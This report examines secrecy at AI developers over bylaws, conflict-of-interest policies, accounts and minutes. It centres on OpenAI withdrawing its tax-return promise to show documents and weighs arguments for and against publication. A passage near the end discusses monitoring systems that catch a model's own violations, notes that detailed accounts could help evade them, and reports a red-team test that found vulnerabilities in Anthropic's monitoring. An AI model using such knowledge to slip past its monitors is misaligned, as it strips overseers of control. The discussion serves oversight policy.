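# Secrecy of Internal Documents at AI Developers and Public Accountability

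## The documents, and OpenAI's withdrawn promise to show them

AI developers, the organisations that build systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, publish a good deal about their products, including test results, rules of use and accounts of safety measures. They publish much less about how they run themselves. They have mostly not released their rules for appointing and removing directors, their conflict-of-interest policies, their full accounts or the reports of their internal inquiries, and US law lets most private companies keep such documents private.

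The subject drew wider attention after December 2023, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, refused to provide documents that it had repeatedly told the US tax authority it would show on request. Such documents mattered more at OpenAI than at an ordinary company because a charity controlled its business, and OpenAI presented that control as the public's assurance that the business would serve humanity ahead of its investors. Whether such an arrangement restrains anyone depends on the wording of a few documents.

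### What the documents contain

Founders create a US corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with a state, and anyone can obtain a copy. The certificate contains the corporation's legal purpose and, if there are shares, the voting rights of each class. The bylaws are the internal rules for choosing, convening and removing directors and for counting their votes. A private company does not have to publish them. A reader could learn from the bylaws how many directors it takes to dismiss a chief executive, how much notice a director must get before a vote, and who can change the rules.

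Some of this information reaches the public through Form 990, the annual return that OpenAI's nonprofit files with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as a US tax-exempt organisation, and which anyone may inspect. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the nonprofit explained that its "members" are whoever serves as its directors at the time, and that the members elect the directors, so the board picks its own successors. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 has no such explanation, although the IRS asks for one from any organisation with members, and in the 2023 return OpenAI reported no significant change to its governing documents since the previous one. OpenAI may have had the rule all along and left it out, or it may have thought the change too small to report, and the bylaws would show which.

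A limited liability company (LLC), the form OpenAI long used for much of its business, has an operating agreement instead of bylaws. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes a clause in OpenAI's agreement that gives the duty to the mission and to the principles of OpenAI's charter "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, have a looser duty. The essay notes that they must balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders. A company could publish the same mission statement on its website under either rule.

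Control can also rest on a trust agreement or a voting agreement. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that has no financial stake in the company but can elect and remove a majority of its directors. The most important terms of such an agreement are the exceptions, which determine who can appoint or dismiss the trustees and who can amend or end the trust.

A conflict-of-interest policy sets out what insiders must declare and who decides when their private interests touch the organisation's business. OpenAI has confirmed in its tax returns that it has one. In the returns for 2022 and 2023, it said only that the Secretary reminds directors and officers of the policy once a year and answers their questions. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 describes a firmer procedure, with an annual disclosure form and oversight by the board's audit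 committee. A reader still cannot tell which interests a director must declare, whether indirect holdings count, or whether a director with a conflict has to leave the room. These questions have practical importance at OpenAI because its chief executive, Sam Altman, has many outside investments.

OpenAI's return for 2022 also shows that four of the eleven people it listed as directors, officers or highly paid staff took part in a "profits interests" scheme, which gave them rights to a share of a related company's future profits. The IRS asks filers to name such people and give the amounts. OpenAI described the scheme and gave the number of participants, but did not name them.

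Financial statements set out revenue, costs and debts. Their notes can also cover related-party transactions, which are deals between an organisation and its directors, executives, large owners or their other businesses. How much a reader learns depends on which entities the statements cover. Consolidated statements combine a parent with its subsidiaries, while a statement for the parent alone can be accurate but contain little information.

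Form 990 has the same weakness. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, an entry in the news organisation's database of nonprofit tax returns, flags conflict-of-interest transactions for 2016 and 2017, before OpenAI set up its for-profit arm. For 2023 and 2024, OpenAI answered that the nonprofit had no reportable business dealings with its directors, its officers or companies they controlled. By then the work had moved to the subsidiaries, and the IRS question covers deals to which the nonprofit itself is a party. A reader therefore learns little about the operating companies from a truthful "no".

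Board minutes record who attended a meeting, what the directors decided and sometimes why. OpenAI has told the IRS that it keeps them. Its return for 2023 lists the leadership changes in the month when its board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Altman was a director and chief executive "through November 19", Emmett Shear was chief executive for the next ten days, and four other directors had left by 29 November. OpenAI had announced the dismissal on 17 November. As expected of a tax form, the return contains no explanation of the two-day difference and no reason for the dismissal, but the minutes might contain both.

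Internal reviews are reports that a board or an executive commissions on the organisation's own conduct, such as a law firm's inquiry into a dismissal or a committee's study of safety procedures. Organisations often release the conclusions but withhold the findings. In its return for 2024, OpenAI describes a 90-day review by its Safety and Security Committee and lists the areas it covered, including independent governance, security and transparency. OpenAI says it adopted the committee's recommendations but does not say what problems, if any, the committee found.

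All of these documents differ from technical information such as model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which are enough to run a copy of it), training methods, source code and the details of security systems. Bylaws, for example, show how the board votes but do not enable anyone to copy the model. The distinction is fairly clear for certificates, bylaws, trust agreements and conflict-of-interest policies. It is less clear for some other documents, since an internal safety review may describe a weakness that an attacker could use, and detailed accounts can reveal how much a developer spends on computing power.

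### What documents can contribute to accountability

Public accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to outsiders who can question it and impose consequences. It requires information, questioning and consequences, and a case can have some of these without the rest. A reporter who obtains a set of bylaws has information and can ask questions, but cannot remove a director. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's charity, could question the organisation about its restructuring plans and attach conditions to them, whether or not the public saw the same papers.

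Publication makes information available, but it doesn't ensure that anyone notices it or that the developer explains it. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* was written by a scholar of nonprofit accountability who noticed in OpenAI's return for 2024 that the mission had changed. In the returns for 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", while in the 2024 return it was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". The change had gone largely unreported, although anyone could read the form. The filing rules gave a reader who noticed the change no right to an explanation.

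### Five developers, five legal forms

What the public can see depends first on what kind of organisation a developer is.

- **OpenAI** was, until October 2025, a Delaware nonprofit corporation in control of for-profit subsidiaries that capped the returns of investors and employees; since then the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, has held about a quarter of the stock of a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and its board has remained in charge of the business.
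- **Anthropic** is a public benefit corporation whose shares have traded on the stock market since November 2026.
- **Google DeepMind** is a part of Alphabet, Google's listed parent company.
- **Meta** is a listed company that develops its AI models in-house.
- **xAI**, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is now the AI division of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

Listed companies must file regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the five developers, only OpenAI has had a tax-exempt charity at its head, so only OpenAI has had to publicly answer the IRS's questions about its governance every year. That is why the best record of a developer changing its mind about disclosure concerns OpenAI, but it does not mean the others were more open.

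### WIRED's request of December 2023

Line 18 in Part VI of Form 990 covers the documents that section 6104 of the tax code requires a charity to let the public inspect: its application for tax exemption, its Form 990 and its return of unrelated business income. In line 19, the IRS asks whether and how the organisation made three other kinds of document available to the public that year: its financial statements, its conflict-of-interest policy and its governing documents. An organisation may answer that it shows none of them, but whatever it answers, an officer signs the return under penalty of perjury.

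OpenAI answered that it did show the documents, writing "Documents available upon request" at line 19 of its returns for both 2021 and 2022.

In December 2023, about a month after the board had dismissed and reinstated Altman, WIRED asked OpenAI for its governing documents and conflict-of-interest policy, and OpenAI declined to provide them. Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024) reports that Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told WIRED that since 2022 the organisation had followed industry standards by not distributing internal documents. The news site DailyAI accepted that making such documents public is unusual, but found the refusal notable because of what OpenAI had said about itself.

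WIRED did get one financial statement, which showed revenue of about $44,000 and left out the for-profit arm. The law already entitled WIRED to that revenue figure, because OpenAI had to show its return for 2022 to anyone who asked. The return lists total revenue of $44,485, of which $42,874 was investment income and $1,611 was donations.

The number was also not a useful measure of OpenAI. According to ProPublica, the nonprofit spent $51.5 million in 2018. Its spending fell to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary. In 2022, when its subsidiaries released ChatGPT, the nonprofit had two employees and spent $1.3 million. Business Standard reports that Microsoft's investment in the for-profit business began at $1 billion and had passed $13 billion by 2024.

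Fuller accounts existed at least from the following year. In its return for 2023, OpenAI told the IRS that independent auditors had examined consolidated financial statements that included the nonprofit. OpenAI had promised at line 19 to show "documents" without saying whose accounts they would cover, so a narrow statement arguably met the literal terms of the promise. The refusal to provide the bylaws and the conflict-of-interest policy can't be defended this way, because the IRS names both kinds of document in the question and OpenAI had answered that they were available.

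WIRED found the same reversal at two smaller nonprofits with links to Altman: OpenResearch, which has run a large study of basic income, and UBI Charitable, which works in the same field. Both had told the IRS that the public could have their documents on request, and both declined when WIRED asked. The three related organisations may have taken the same legal advice, or the sentence may have been a stock phrase that none of them expected anyone to act on. The second explanation is more innocent, but it would make the answers at line 19 weaker evidence of what an organisation will show.

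### Did the policy change in 2022?

OpenAI's explanation that it stopped distributing internal documents in 2022 conflicts with its return for that year, which still offered them. The return includes the nonprofit's balances on 31 December 2022, so OpenAI can only have completed it in 2023.

One possible explanation for the dates is that OpenAI changed its policy late in 2022. Line 19 covers what the organisation did "during the tax year", so the old answer would have been true for most of that year. But the return would then be a poor guide for anyone who used it to ask for the documents, as WIRED did.

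The other possibility is that the accountants copied the sentence from the year before. The 2021 and 2022 returns count somewhat against this, because OpenAI revised the entries around line 19 and the offer to show documents remained. In the 2021 return, the Secretary was to present the form "to the board or their designee"; in the 2022 return, this became "the board reviews and approves the full Form 990". OpenAI also added a note that it had no whistleblower policy yet and would adopt one "as part of an overall governance update". So somebody went through the governance answers with care, and by OpenAI's own account the board approved the result.

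The only dated statements that OpenAI made to a public authority contradict the spokesperson's account or fit it poorly, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known of the new policy before WIRED asked. This does not prove that OpenAI made up the 2022 policy to answer WIRED, since it could have adopted the policy internally and forgotten to correct a form.

### The answer since then

OpenAI changed the entry at line 19 of its tax return eleven months after the request. The return for 2023, which Altman signed on 13 November 2024, reads "No documents available to the public except as required by law." This is more restrictive than OpenAI's earlier practice, because the new wording also covers financial statements, and OpenAI had given WIRED one. The return for 2024, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, repeats the sentence word for word.

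OpenAI's return for 2024 shows the effect of the new policy. OpenAI told the IRS that it had made significant changes to its governing documents since the previous return, but the only change it described was its renaming from OpenAI Inc. to the OpenAI Foundation on 28 October 2025. The restructuring took place that same month, and as part of it OpenAI agreed with the two attorneys general on new terms for the charity's control of the business. The return also shows that the board grew from three voting directors at the end of 2023 to nine a year later, eight of them independent. It does not include the rules under which those nine govern.

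The return for 2025 reached the public through The New York Times in December 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on that filing, puts the foundation's assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, chiefly shares and warrants, which would make it the largest charity in the United States by assets. A year earlier, the foundation had reported assets of $14.7 million. IT之家 also reports that the foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, but does not include the foundation's answer at line 19.

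The jump from millions to billions came with the restructuring, which clarified the nonprofit's ownership stake in the company. OpenAI valued that stake at $130 billion at the time, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The nonprofit had controlled the business all along, but its earlier tax returns gave almost no hint of the sums involved. In the same article, Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who specialises in nonprofits, cautioned that the tax forms are poorly suited to showing what OpenAI does or how far its work serves its charitable mission. He said people look at the money, when an equally important question is whether the product serves humanity as OpenAI intended.

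OpenAI Group, the company that makes the product, is not a charity and does not file a Form 990. As a public benefit corporation, it must report on how it pursues its public purpose, but Business Standard notes that its board decides which benefits and harms to include.

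## The developers' case for keeping internal documents private

OpenAI has given reasons for keeping internal documents private in a spokesperson's remark, its tax returns, its court papers and a notice about a possible stock-market listing. Other reasons are inferred from similar cases, where judges have accepted them or other organisations have argued them. These would make sense for an AI developer, but OpenAI's reported answer to WIRED in 2023 did not include them.

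### Law and custom

The simplest reason for keeping internal documents private is that a developer already files everything the law requires. OpenAI relied on this argument in its revised answer to the IRS. On this view, legislators have weighed the public's interest against an organisation's privacy, and a developer that discloses more than they require takes on a burden that its rivals avoid. The argument supports OpenAI's right to withhold any document that the law leaves private, but it includes no claim that publishing the document would cause harm.

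The spokesperson's 2023 appeal to industry standards has a practical basis. If only one developer publishes its bylaws, reporters and opposing lawyers will examine each odd clause with no rival's bylaws for comparison. The same argument could apply to any internal document, provided that comparable organisations also withhold it.

### Rivals and trade secrets

OpenAI has been more specific about the danger from competitors. OpenAI (2025) gave an example in its counterclaims against Elon Musk, who helped found the organisation and left its board in 2018. In spring 2023, according to OpenAI, Musk's personal lawyer demanded "confidential and commercially sensitive internal documents", presenting Musk as a worried former donor and director. Musk had incorporated a competitor, xAI, that March but had not yet announced it. When OpenAI asked for "customary restrictions" on the use of the information,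 the lawyer replied that OpenAI would "regret this conversation". Two weeks after Musk gained access to the documents, he criticised OpenAI on national television.

This is one side's account in a lawsuit, and OpenAI did not identify the documents or allege that xAI used them. But the episode illustrates that a developer cannot always tell a concerned donor from a competitor, and publishing internal documents would help both.

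OpenAI's lawyers wrote to California's attorney general in May 2025 that the company's most powerful detractors had sponsored a false narrative "to advance their own commercial interests", according to the newsletter Obsolete, which obtained the letter. Not for Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, replied that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from one.

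Financial accounts and contracts are the documents most useful to a rival. A competitor that knew how much computing power a developer had ordered could estimate the size and timing of the developer's next model. A supplier could hold out for the same price as another supplier if it knew what the other charged. OpenAI said in its counterclaims that it had never made its financial projections public.

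Anthropic was slow to disclose its commitments to suppliers even as it prepared to sell shares. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that the company left its table of contractual obligations blank in its first confidential draft, in five amended drafts and in the public filing of 26 October 2026. Anthropic filled in the table a week later, showing a total of $895.4 billion. Fear of rivals might explain the delay, but so might unfinished negotiations or bookkeeping.

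The law protects some of this information as trade secrets. The definition in the US Code (2021) extends to "financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information", so a trade secret need not be a formula or a piece of code. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for California and other western states, divides the test into three steps:

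1. The information is actually secret: other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. The information has economic value of its own, actual or potential, because it is secret.

A contract for computing power can pass all three steps if the developer restricts who sees it and a rival could use the prices. A certificate of incorporation fails the first step because it is a public record. A bylaw on removing directors may pass the first two steps but will usually fail the third, because knowing how many votes it takes to remove a director does not help a competitor build a better model or negotiate a lower price.

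A developer could answer that the rule would help someone trying to take control. In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI said one of the investors had suggested on television that the aim was to get "behind the wall". But OpenAI's nonprofit has no shares for a bidder to buy, and its directors choose their own successors. A bidder would learn from the bylaws how many directors to persuade, which is a small advantage.

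Trade secret law also lets developers choose whether to publish their information, while giving them a remedy against people who take it. xAI sought this remedy when it sued OpenAI. OpenAI's *Answer and Affirmative Defenses* called the suit groundless and an attempt to frighten xAI employees out of leaving. The dispute was about staff who changed employers, not about either company's bylaws.

### Investors and partners

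Investors and suppliers often negotiate on the understanding that the terms will stay private. If one investor wins a special right, the next may ask for it too. *Obsolete* reports that SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, put $30 billion into OpenAI with a right to take back $10 billion if the company's restructuring did not go ahead. A developer would have good reason to keep such a term from other investors while still bargaining with them.

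This reason is an inference in OpenAI's case. An investment fund stated it most clearly in *Leo Investments v. Tomales Bay Capital* (2026), when it asked a Delaware court to keep its investors' names confidential. The fund argued that disclosure would damage the investors' trust and that "target companies may think twice" about accepting its money. The judge refused because the fund had offered only general harms, without specific support. A developer would do better to point to a specific negotiation and term.

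A developer can also disclose the outline of a deal without the contract. OpenAI did this in its counterclaims, when it argued that it needed a simpler structure. Without giving names or amounts, it said that investors had insisted on conditions that released them from some funding commitments, or let them redeem their money with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify.

The need to keep negotiations confidential could justify withholding investment agreements, supply contracts and perhaps a voting agreement that an investor negotiated. That reason barely applies to a conflict-of-interest policy, which the board writes for its own members.

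### Candour and legal privilege

Directors who expect reporters to read the board's minutes may raise doubts about a chief executive by telephone instead of in a meeting. The minutes would then omit those doubts, so publication could leave later directors or an attorney general with less information.

The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about lawyers in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). It repeated an earlier warning that, if opponents could obtain a lawyer's working papers, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". Applying this to boardrooms is an inference. Unlike lawyers' private notes, minutes help directors show that they did their duty, which gives directors a reason to keep them. The argument is still plausible for minutes, staff complaints and frank internal reviews. It does not apply to bylaws, which record finished rules, not what anyone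 said while drafting them.

Attorney-client privilege is a separate and firmer protection. It allows a client to refuse to reveal confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, even to a court, so that clients can tell their lawyers everything and get sound advice. In *Upjohn*, a company's lawyers had sent managers questionnaires about possibly illegal payments to foreign officials, and the tax authority demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that the privilege protected the answers, even those from employees well below senior management.

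The Ninth Circuit applies an eight-part test for attorney-client privilege, set out in *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025). When a client seeks legal advice from a professional legal adviser acting in that role, the privilege covers communications that the client makes in confidence and that relate to that purpose. The client can insist that these communications be permanently protected from disclosure by either of them, unless the client has waived the protection. If a document has both a legal and a business purpose, the court determines which was primary.

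*Greer* shows how far legal privilege can reach. San Diego's sheriff had a board that reviewed deaths in the county jail, and the department's chief legal adviser was a member. News organisations wanted the board's reports to explain the high rate of deaths and injuries. The trial judge ordered the county to hand them over, finding that the board served several purposes besides legal advice. The appeals court reversed the order by two votes to one. It held that the board's main purpose was to assess the county's legal liability and avoid further liability, and that finding out what had happened was a necessary part of that work. The dissenting judge would have removed the privileged passages and released the rest.

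In the Ninth Circuit, where OpenAI is based, a developer that set up a similar board to review safety incidents could probably claim privilege for the full reports if a lawyer was present and the board's main concern was legal liability. A technical review that engineers ran for engineering reasons would be harder to protect, even if someone later sent a copy to the legal department.

Privilege does not cover the underlying facts. In *Upjohn*, the tax authority could still question employees about the payments, and it had already interviewed about 25 of them. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025), a law firm's alert, warns that people often misread this limit as a right to see a lawyer's notes. The limit helps reporters much less than it helps investigators and opponents in court, who can compel answers.

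A client may waive privilege, but difficulty arises when it wants to release only the favourable part of the privileged material. OpenAI had publicly announced the results of an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale into Altman's dismissal. As Musk's case against OpenAI approached trial, Musk objected to evidence about the inquiry, partly because of what he called selective disclosures of privileged material. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had investigated independently. The judge did not want a separate trial about the inquiry, and also excluded the press release.

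Privilege can therefore cover a law firm's report, a memo of advice and the passages of board minutes that record it. It does not cover bylaws or a conflict-of-interest policy merely because a lawyer drafted them. Once the board adopts them, they are the organisation's rules rather than confidential communications seeking or giving legal advice.

### Security, staff and lawsuits

Publishing some internal documents could help an intruder or expose an employee. For example, a safety review might describe an unfixed weakness, and minutes might identify the person who complained about an executive. This reason is an inference, but a strong one for the passages that carry these risks. It rarely justifies withholding a whole document, because an organisation can delete a name or a technical detail. In Musk's case, the judge let him black out one sentence of a filing and refused most of the other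 requests for secrecy in the same batch.

The fear of lawsuits applies more widely, to any document that contains a promise. When Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, he argued that its certificate of incorporation, a 2015 email exchange with Altman and a blog post together made a binding contract. He withdrew the suit the day before a hearing and later brought another in federal court, where an advisory jury found in 2026 that he had waited too long. OpenAI complained in its counterclaims that each phase of Musk's campaign, including what it called a "pretextual corporate records demand", had forced it to spend money or staff time. Bylaws and conflict-of-interest rules contain more exact commitments than a blog post, so they would give an opponent more grounds to sue.

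OpenAI presented these costs as harm done by Musk, not as a reason to withhold its bylaws. Secrecy would not have prevented the first suit, because the certificate and the blog post were already public and Musk had the emails. Judges also give little weight to the fear of litigation by itself. In *Apple Inc. v. Rivos Inc.* (2024), the same federal district court explained that a threat to trade secrets can justify sealing a court record, but that embarrassment or "exposure to further litigation" cannot do so alone. The standard applies to court records, not to a company's own files, but it indicates which harms judges take seriously.

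### Preparing for a stock-market listing

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had given the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus (Form S-1), the disclosure document a company files before selling shares to the public. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) added that a listing might be some way off, because some things the company wanted to do, which it did not name, were "likely easier as a private company". The newspaper Mint pointed out that a listing would force OpenAI to publish audited revenue and costs for the first time. Privacy may have been part of the attraction, but OpenAI was also discussing a possible government stake in the company, and it may have wanted to settle such matters before it had public shareholders.

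Preparing the documents is unlikely to be the main obstacle. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in April that it was "good hygiene" for a company of its size to act like a public one. Patria.cz's *Anthropic plánuje v příštím roce IPO*, citing the Financial Times, reports that an Anthropic spokesperson made a similar remark in December 2025.

Securities law gives a company preparing to list another reason to stay silent. A company may not promote its shares before investors can read a proper prospectus, and an optimistic public statement can count as an unlawful offer. Rule 135 permits a short notice that an offering is planned. OpenAI relied on this rule in June, a week after Anthropic did, according to Verdict's *Anthropic takes step toward potential IPO with SEC draft filing*. Confidential review also gives a company time to correct its figures before investors act on them.

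These limits mainly affect forecasts, sales talk and selected financial results, and publishing the text of a bylaw would do little to promote shares. The silence is also temporary, because a company must make its filing public at least 15 days before executives start pitching the shares to investors, according to International Business Times Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*. The limits also cannot explain a refusal in 2023, because the filing came in 2026.

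### Which reasons cover which documents

The table shows which documents each reason would justify withholding if the reason were true. Only law, custom and the fear of lawsuits clearly apply to bylaws and conflict-of-interest policies, and of those three, only the fear of lawsuits concerns a harm that disclosure could cause.

| Reason | Stated or inferred | Bylaws, trust agreements and conflict-of-interest policies | Accounts and contracts | Minutes and internal reviews |
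|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law does not require publication | Stated by OpenAI | Yes | Yes, unless the company lists its shares | Yes |
| Comparable organisations withhold them | Stated by OpenAI | Yes, if the comparison holds | Yes, if the comparison holds | Yes, if the comparison holds |
| Rivals would learn prices, suppliers and plans | Stated by OpenAI, about projections and unnamed internal documents | Hardly | Yes | Passages on strategy |
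| Investors and partners expect confidentiality | Inferred | Only terms that an investor negotiated | Yes, chiefly contracts | Passages on negotiations |
| People write candidly only in private | Inferred | No | No | Yes |
| Legal advice is privileged | Inferred | No | Only advice about them | Legal advice, and reviews made mainly to obtain it |
| Disclosure would help intruders or expose staff | Inferred | No | A few details | Some passages |
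| Published rules invite lawsuits | Inferred from OpenAI's complaints about Musk | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Securities law restricts statements before a listing | Inferred from the companies' use of Rule 135 | Hardly | Forecasts and selected results, for a limited time | Hardly |

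## The case for opening the documents, to the public or to overseers only

People who want AI developers to open their internal documents disagree about who should read them. Some want the documents published, while others would send sensitive papers to overseers and give the public a summary. Sceptics expect little from either approach, because a reader who discovers a broken promise may have no way to enforce it.

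### Publication to everyone

The case for publication begins with the developers' own claims. OpenAI wrote in its charter that its primary fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to act in someone else's interest, is to humanity. The coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring put this claim in legal terms in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), its open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The letter argues that OpenAI's nonprofit exists for a charitable purpose and that the public is the beneficiary, so the directors owe the public a duty that the attorneys general can enforce.

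A lack of documents limited the signatories' own analysis. They listed six safeguards and tried to establish whether each would survive the restructuring OpenAI was then planning. They had to write "unknown" for both the commitment to a majority of independent directors and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to success. They relied on rumour for the cap on investors' profits.

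They could at least quote a rule about conflicts of interest. OpenAI had announced in 2019 that only a minority of its directors could hold financial stakes in the for-profit arm, and that directors with a stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But the announcement does not show whether the board wrote this rule into its bylaws, or whether the board could later drop it without telling anyone.

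The Midas Project, run by Tyler Johnston, and another watchdog group compiled the OpenAI Files, a public collection of documented concerns about the company. In their announcement, the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Johnston made a broader claim about the duty to humanity, describing it as "a legal obligation to every reader of this report". Fortune (2025) reported that the compilers wanted reforms to secure public accountability, including stronger oversight and the preservation of the profit caps.

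Johnston's claim is too strong as a statement of law. The coalition says the attorneys general enforce the duty on the public's behalf, so the duty gives them a good case for seeing OpenAI's papers and an ordinary reader a weaker one.

A better argument for publication is that OpenAI used its governance to win trust. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that the company's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission, and he listed the safeguards. Seven months later OpenAI declined to show WIRED the documents that would contain those safeguards. When a developer cites a rule to win trust, its audience can fairly ask to read the rule. This argument also applies to developers that are not charities. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, quotes mission statements from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that all promise to benefit humanity.

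In August 2025, signatories to another open letter put seven questions directly to OpenAI. According to Encode, an AI advocacy group, these included questions about the directors' potential financial conflicts and the nonprofit's operating agreement with its for-profit subsidiary. Futurism's *Demand and Deliver* reports that the signatories wanted "at least a basic level of transparency" about OpenAI's legal commitments to the public. One signatory, Helen Toner, had been on the board that dismissed Altman and had presumably read the bylaws, but she still thought the public needed answers.

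Investors also have an interest in disclosure. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, wrote in Fortune (2026) that it had urged the SEC to make OpenAI fully disclose its governance risks before any listing. The coalition warned of undisclosed conflicts and unresolved legal questions, since OpenAI would be the first charity-controlled company to sell shares to the public.

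Developers object that publication helps their rivals. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) answer by separating governance information from capability information. Governance information gives a rival little help, so a laboratory could publish it now, without waiting for competitors to do the same or for a law to require it. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its charter, which said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published but to make sharing work on safety, policy and standards more important.

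Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish a "governance map" of who can halt the training or release of a model, who can override that person, and which body must learn of the override. To answer adequately, a laboratory would have to give a named person, a date and a number that others can measure. It would also have to describe an occasion when someone used or tested the power to halt, or admit that nobody has. Bylaws would supply only the top level of this map, such as the board vote needed to remove a chief executive.

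The distinction between governance and capability is clear for a bylaw but less clear for some of the paper's other proposals. The paper also calls for laboratories to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A rival could learn something about a developer's pace from the building time. The paper also concedes that a governance map shows where to apply pressure, so someone who wanted a model released early would know whom to lobby or threaten. Naming individuals creates this risk, but a company can publish its voting rules without naming anyone.

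The authors list fifty mechanisms from other fields to show that their demand is an old one, including the prospectus, the accounts that British companies publish in return for limited liability, and the register of members' financial interests that the House of Commons set up in 1974. They offer these as illustrations, not as evidence that they would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

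### Full papers for overseers, a summary for the public

Many internal documents mix harmless material with passages that could hurt someone. Supporters of tiered disclosure would divide such documents rather than publish or withhold them whole. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose this for records of important decisions. A supervisor inside the laboratory, whom the laboratory does not pay and cannot dismiss, would read the whole record. The public would learn from a summary that the record exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it, and what happened. Anything left out of the summary would need a stated reason and a time limit.

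The supervisor would keep the challengers' names private, so that a junior employee could object without being penalized. This answers much of the developers' argument that people write candidly only in private, but it offers less protection to the person who makes the decision, whose name would be public. The proposal acknowledges that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend.

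*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what belongs in each tier. It covers models that developers use for their own sensitive work, such as writing research code, generating training data or testing other models. Outsiders often cannot try these models, so they depend on what the developer discloses. The paper sorts the information into four categories and weighs the benefit of disclosing each against the risk.

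Under the proposal, developers would report how their internal models relate to their public ones, how the internal models score on tests of AI research skills, and what share of the computing power for running models internally these models use. Outsiders could then notice a jump in ability before a product launch, but so could rivals, who might speed up their own work in response. To limit this risk, developers would give some details to regulators and auditors first, publish them after a short delay, and replace exact computing figures with broad summaries.

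The usage category includes the tasks that the models perform, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These facts indicate how far a mistake could spread, but they could also reveal a developer's methods or embarrass it. A general description, such as "coding assistance", protects the methods. The paper acknowledges that some risk of embarrassment is unavoidable, because a regulator who reads the details may still object to them.

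Safety mitigations include alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch violations by a user or by the model itself. A developer can usually describe its alignment practices without exposing a weakness. A detailed account of a monitoring system could help someone evade it, so the developer should share that account only with trusted outsiders, who may find faults the developer has missed. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

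The governance category is the closest to bylaws and conflict-of-interest policies, although its questions cover neither. They are about which uses of internal models the developer forbids, how employees can report problems, which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, how it reviews its practices, and who has access to the models.

The question about access shows how the tiers would work. An answer would let outsiders judge how many people could steal or misuse a powerful model, and whether a few insiders control it. But an intruder could use a complete list of names to choose targets. Under the proposal, the developer would publish the approximate number of employees with access, their seniority and any levels of access, and send the details to a regulator or auditor through a secure channel. It might announce that about 200 employees can use its strongest internal model and that only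 a small security team can change the model's restrictions. An auditor with the names could check the public figure against the access logs.

Charnock and colleagues see two side effects of making governance public. A developer that expects to publish its findings may not look as hard for problems, and one with weak rules may defend them by pointing to a rival whose rules are weaker. They argue that confidential review reduces the first danger because a developer is more willing to cooperate if the results will not damage its reputation.

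Tiered disclosure produces different results for different internal documents. A board could publish its conflict-of-interest policy and give the directors' individual declarations to an attorney general. It could publish a list of decisions from its minutes and keep the discussion confidential. Bylaws contain almost nothing confidential, so a developer that applies the method consistently will publish them in full. Tiered disclosure is therefore a reason to withhold passages that a developer can identify as sensitive, but it gives little support to a refusal as broad as the one WIRED received.

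One weakness of the scheme is that Charnock and colleagues would let developers decide what goes in each tier until the risks are clearer. They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify a report without access to the models, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later hold a written statement against them. OpenAI's experience with its tax returns partly supports this. WIRED could expose the reversal because the promise was in writing, but OpenAI still withheld the documents and later changed the answer.

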